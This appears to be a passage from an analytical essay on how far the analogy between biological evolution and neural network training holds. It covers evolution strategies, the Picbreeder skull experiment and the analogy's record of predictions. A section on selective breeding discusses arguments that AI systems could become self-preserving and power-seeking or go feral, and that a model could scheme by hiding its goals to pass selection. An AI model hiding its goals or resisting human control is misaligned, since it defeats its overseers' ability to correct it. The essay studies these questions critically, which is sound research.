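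If every individual in a population had the same weights, selection could not change the population until new mutations arose, whereas gradient descent could still update a model with those weights. Because gradient descent doesn't depend on variation, we shouldn't assume that training preserves it. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution in this respect, because a model learns nothing from a prompt when all its sampled outputs earn the same reward.

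Defenders of the comparison can also treat a network's circuits, groups of connected units that perform a particular function, as the population. *Selection As Noisy Channel* cites experiments by Ahuja and colleagues on transformers trained on artificial grammars, in which circuits that generalise poorly are replaced by better ones as more data arrive, so competition reasonably describes some training runs. But circuits don't have offspring, and a single update can change all of them at once or merge two into one.

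### Blind mutations and computed gradients

Mutations are random with respect to fitness, while gradient steps are computed to lower the loss, and this difference grows with the number of parameters. In a network with a billion weights, a random step typically changes the loss by about 1/40,000 as much, to first order, as a gradient step of the same length, and it is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it.

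An organism whose random mutations are often useful has a large advantage, because evolution has no other source of new variants. A network gains less from this property, since the gradient already finds a useful direction. This difference weakens the case for expecting networks to develop the same kind of organisation as genomes. Defenders of the comparison can reply that the gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, and that the network's structure still determines which improvements those changes can produce.

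Evolution and gradient descent may also favour different kinds of simplicity. In the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, a critic points out that one mutation can change how a protein folds, which changes how a brain develops and eventually how an animal behaves. The mutation is simple even if simulating its effects would take an enormous amount of computing. A standard network calculates its output in a limited number of successive steps, so gradient descent finds solutions that fit within them. A solution that evolution finds easily may therefore be very hard for a network to learn.

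Evolution strategies offer a way to study the difference on networks themselves. These methods make many copies of a network, add random noise to each copy's weights, score the copies and move the average weights towards those that did best. With very little noise and enough copies, this approximates a gradient step. With more noise, the method improves the average score of the noisy copies, which is approximately

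average score ≈ score at the centre − ½ × noise variance × curvature

Suppose one peak has a score of 1.0 and a curvature of 100, and another has a score of 0.9 and a curvature of 4. If noisy copies of a network are spread around each peak with a variance of 0.01, their average scores are 0.5 and 0.88. The copies score higher around the lower, broader peak, although a single network without noise would score higher at the sharp one.

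Evolution strategies and gradient descent can favour different solutions even when they have the same objective. Lehman and colleagues argued in 2018 that evolution strategies do more than approximate a gradient, and a commenter on *Optimisation* cites work in which the two methods produced different behaviour in a language model. What holds for an evolving population may therefore not hold for a network trained by gradient descent. These results don't show which method is closer to natural evolution, which, unlike evolution strategies, doesn't make all its copies from a central network.

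### What the genome leaves for the animal to learn

Another objection is that a genome mostly specifies how an animal will develop and learn, while a network's weights contain what the network has learned. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.3 billion in 20 years. What it learned is lost when the animal dies, except for what others have picked up through culture. Evolution changes the genome slightly between generations, and each new brain starts learning again. Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues from the weights that pretraining produced.

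A person born today learns from today's surroundings and rewards, so ancient and modern people are more like two training runs of the same learning system on different data than like one trained model facing new inputs. The usual argument from contraception treats people as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. Because of this difference, people's use of contraception is poor evidence of how far a trained model's goals will change after training.

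The same objection applies to predictions that AI will suddenly become far more capable, as people did once culture let each generation build on what the last had learned. Before then, human brains made vast numbers of updates and lost nearly all of them. AI developers don't use billions of times as much computing on a learner inside the model as on training the model, and then discard what that learner learned. AI progress could still accelerate, for instance if AI systems improved their own training, but we couldn't predict when from human evolution.

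Defenders of the analogy reply that it was originally meant only to show that selecting for something does not necessarily produce creatures that want it. The objection does not refute this point, but the CoinRun agents already demonstrate something similar in a neural network, without the complications of genes, brains and culture. Defenders also point out that language models can learn from the text of a conversation, which somewhat resembles learning within a lifetime. However, what a model learns this way usually depends on a short text, while its weights store everything it learned from training.

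Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated the biological arrangement more closely by evolving the starting weights of small networks. In each generation, every network learned a task by gradient descent, and selection then favoured those that did best. The offspring inherited their parents' starting weights with some random changes, but nothing the parents had learned.

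In one task, networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Networks that had not evolved needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target accuracy. After 4,000 generations of evolution, networks needed 148, although they still performed badly before learning. The unevolved networks separated plants from animals before distinguishing birds from fish, while the evolved ones learned all levels of category at about the same time.

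The journal's editors called Midler and Vazquez's study useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that went through the same learning and random changes without selection, to show that selection was responsible. Another noted that the method closely resembles earlier ones and that the results probably depend heavily on its settings. The evolved networks could not master the task in the 100 learning passes they had in each generation, but 148 passes were enough. This reviewer suggested that evolution had simply pushed the network's responses to every item far apart, which would make the facts easy to learn in any order.

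With 100 networks per generation, evolution also used about 40 million passes to save roughly 1,450. That would be worthwhile only if many later learners could start from the same weights, as many fine-tuned models start from one pretrained model. But the experiment selected networks for how well they learned, whereas pretraining adjusts a model to predict text.

### Whether anything selected the pretrained core

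The core processes that Gerhart and Kirschner describe have lasted through hundreds of millions of years of changing conditions, while a language model's pretrained features have been through no comparable test. Ordinary pretraining does not directly reward a model for being easy to fine-tune, although developers may select for this to some extent if they choose training methods whose models fine-tune well.

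Pretraining could produce a flexible core as a by-product, as Gerhart and Kirschner think evolution did. Text covers many subjects, so features that help with several of them will often help with new tasks. But the parallel with evolution under changing goals is imperfect, because developers usually mix their training texts together, which is more like switching goals very rapidly. In the work of Kouvaris and colleagues, very rapid switching left gene networks with a compromise between the goals. A language model can avoid such a compromise because the text it is reading indicates which kind of continuation to produce.

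Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, doubt that today's networks have the right structure. They compare machine learning to 20th-century evolutionary theory, which explained how selection changes gene frequencies but left out how genes build a body. They argue that ordinary networks lack the modular organisation of organisms, so learning a new task tends to destroy what the network knew before. They propose learning systems based on weak linkage and other principles of development. Short fine-tuning of language models destroys less, usually leaving most features usable, but those features need not form neat modules that training can rearrange.

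*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration of this concern. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each network took the position of a pixel and returned its colour, so its behaviour on all possible inputs formed one picture. Users chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and these became the parents of a new set with mutations. Users had no fixed target, and the networks could grow as they evolved.

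Kumar and colleagues started with an evolved network that draws a skull and converted it into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then gave a copy of that design new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The pictures looked identical, but the networks produced them differently. The evolved network represented the skull's left-right symmetry early and used it throughout. In the network trained by gradient descent, the symmetry appeared only in the final output, after 12 layers of mostly disorderly patterns.

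Both networks produced the same image of a skull, but the difference between them showed when the researchers changed individual weights. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the image in meaningless ways. The evolved network's images also varied more meaningfully when the researchers changed many weights at once in random directions, so the result doesn't depend on looking at one weight at a time.

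The experiment does not show that evolution produces better organisation than gradient descent. The evolved network developed through a long series of pictures that people found interesting, while the trained network had to copy the finished picture of a skull from the start. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this fixed target, rather than gradient descent, may have caused the trained network's disorder, and they expect evolution with a fixed target to produce disorder too. Researchers could separate these explanations by evolving a network towards the finished skull and using gradient descent to train another on the whole series of earlier pictures.

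It is also uncertain whether the result applies to language models. Kumar and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 (2020), which correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in three trials but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese in three others. This suggests its method of adding depended on what it was counting. They note that such errors become harder to find in larger models, though the disorder behind them might remain.

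### Selective breeding and selfish machines

Selective breeding resembles training more closely than natural selection does in one respect, because people direct it. Breeders choose which traits to favour and what surroundings the animals live in, much as developers choose the training data and rewards. Dogs, which people have bred to live with them, are therefore a more relevant precedent than wild animals for what deliberate selection can achieve.

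Breeding still relies on random mutations, so it lacks the precision of a gradient. Learning in the brain may be a better comparison in that respect, since it also makes many fine adjustments to one system. But a parent or teacher can't freely redesign the brain's basic rewards, which come from evolution, so the two comparisons match different parts of training.

The dispute over whether AI systems will become selfish centres on who controls selection. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI because AI systems vary, some spread more than others, and later systems inherit features of earlier ones. In nature, these conditions usually produce selfish creatures, so he expects them to favour AI systems that preserve themselves and seek power.

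Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that domesticated animals meet the same conditions. People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and often kill aggressive ones or keep them from breeding. In the same way, people can favour cooperative AI systems over selfish ones as long as they decide which systems to copy, improve or abandon. Developers also redesign systems in large steps and borrow features from competitors, which makes AI development even less like natural selection.

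Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing efficiently. Their conclusion would change if AI systems went feral, meaning that the systems copied themselves and competed for resources without human control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could then favour dangerous traits.

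A selfish system might also behave well to pass selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the system is already selfish, so selection can't have made it selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it does not rule out scheming, because according to the arguments for scheming, a hidden goal could come from the inductive bias of training. Human control also doesn't guarantee that people select what they intend. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that breeders can act only on traits they can see. Training likewise cannot act directly on a model's motives, because they are not visible.

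### What the comparison has predicted

A useful comparison should tell researchers something they could not have worked out from neural networks alone. In *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, a defender lists facts that evolution would have led us to expect:

- Models can fit their training data too closely, as species can become too specialised for one environment.
- Networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones, as species lose structures they no longer use.
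- Training works best at an intermediate step size, as evolution does at an intermediate mutation rate.
- Training a model to resist hostile inputs often makes it worse at ordinary tasks, as antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to others when there are no antibiotics.

The critic replies that researchers already knew these facts, and that fitting an analogy to known results is much easier than predicting new ones. The critic argues that even a little specific knowledge of deep learning gives better guidance than the analogy does. The brain has a better record as a source of ideas. It inspired network designs for recognising images and the practice of replaying past experience in reinforcement learning, while the critic knows of no advance in deep learning inspired by evolution.

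Their exchange about step size illustrates the problem. The critic points out that developers usually reduce the step size during training and sees no equivalent in evolution. The defender answers that complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA, so someone clever might have predicted the practice, but doesn't name anyone who did. The defender also argues that an analogy could predict general facts well without suggesting new designs, so counting inventions may be an unfair test.

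Researchers have also used ideas from machine learning to understand evolution. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, uses them to think about how evolution finds general solutions, such as an animal's ability to recognise any kind of snake rather than only the outline of a rattlesnake. Kouvaris and colleagues used machine-learning methods for reducing overfitting to explain how gene networks produce useful new forms.

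The prediction about overlapping behaviours does not need biology either, because it follows from the tangent kernel. The persona explanation already implies that changing the pretraining text would change which bad behaviours spread together, so that idea does not depend on biology.

Kouvaris and colleagues found that gene networks generalise best when goals change at an intermediate rate. The usual advice for neural networks is to shuffle tasks together, because learning them one after another causes forgetting. If the comparison with evolution holds here, training a network on related tasks in blocks of intermediate length should sometimes make it better at learning new combinations of them, even if it forgets more. Researchers could test this by giving identical networks the same examples, either shuffled or in blocks of different lengths, and measuring how quickly each network learns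 a new combination.
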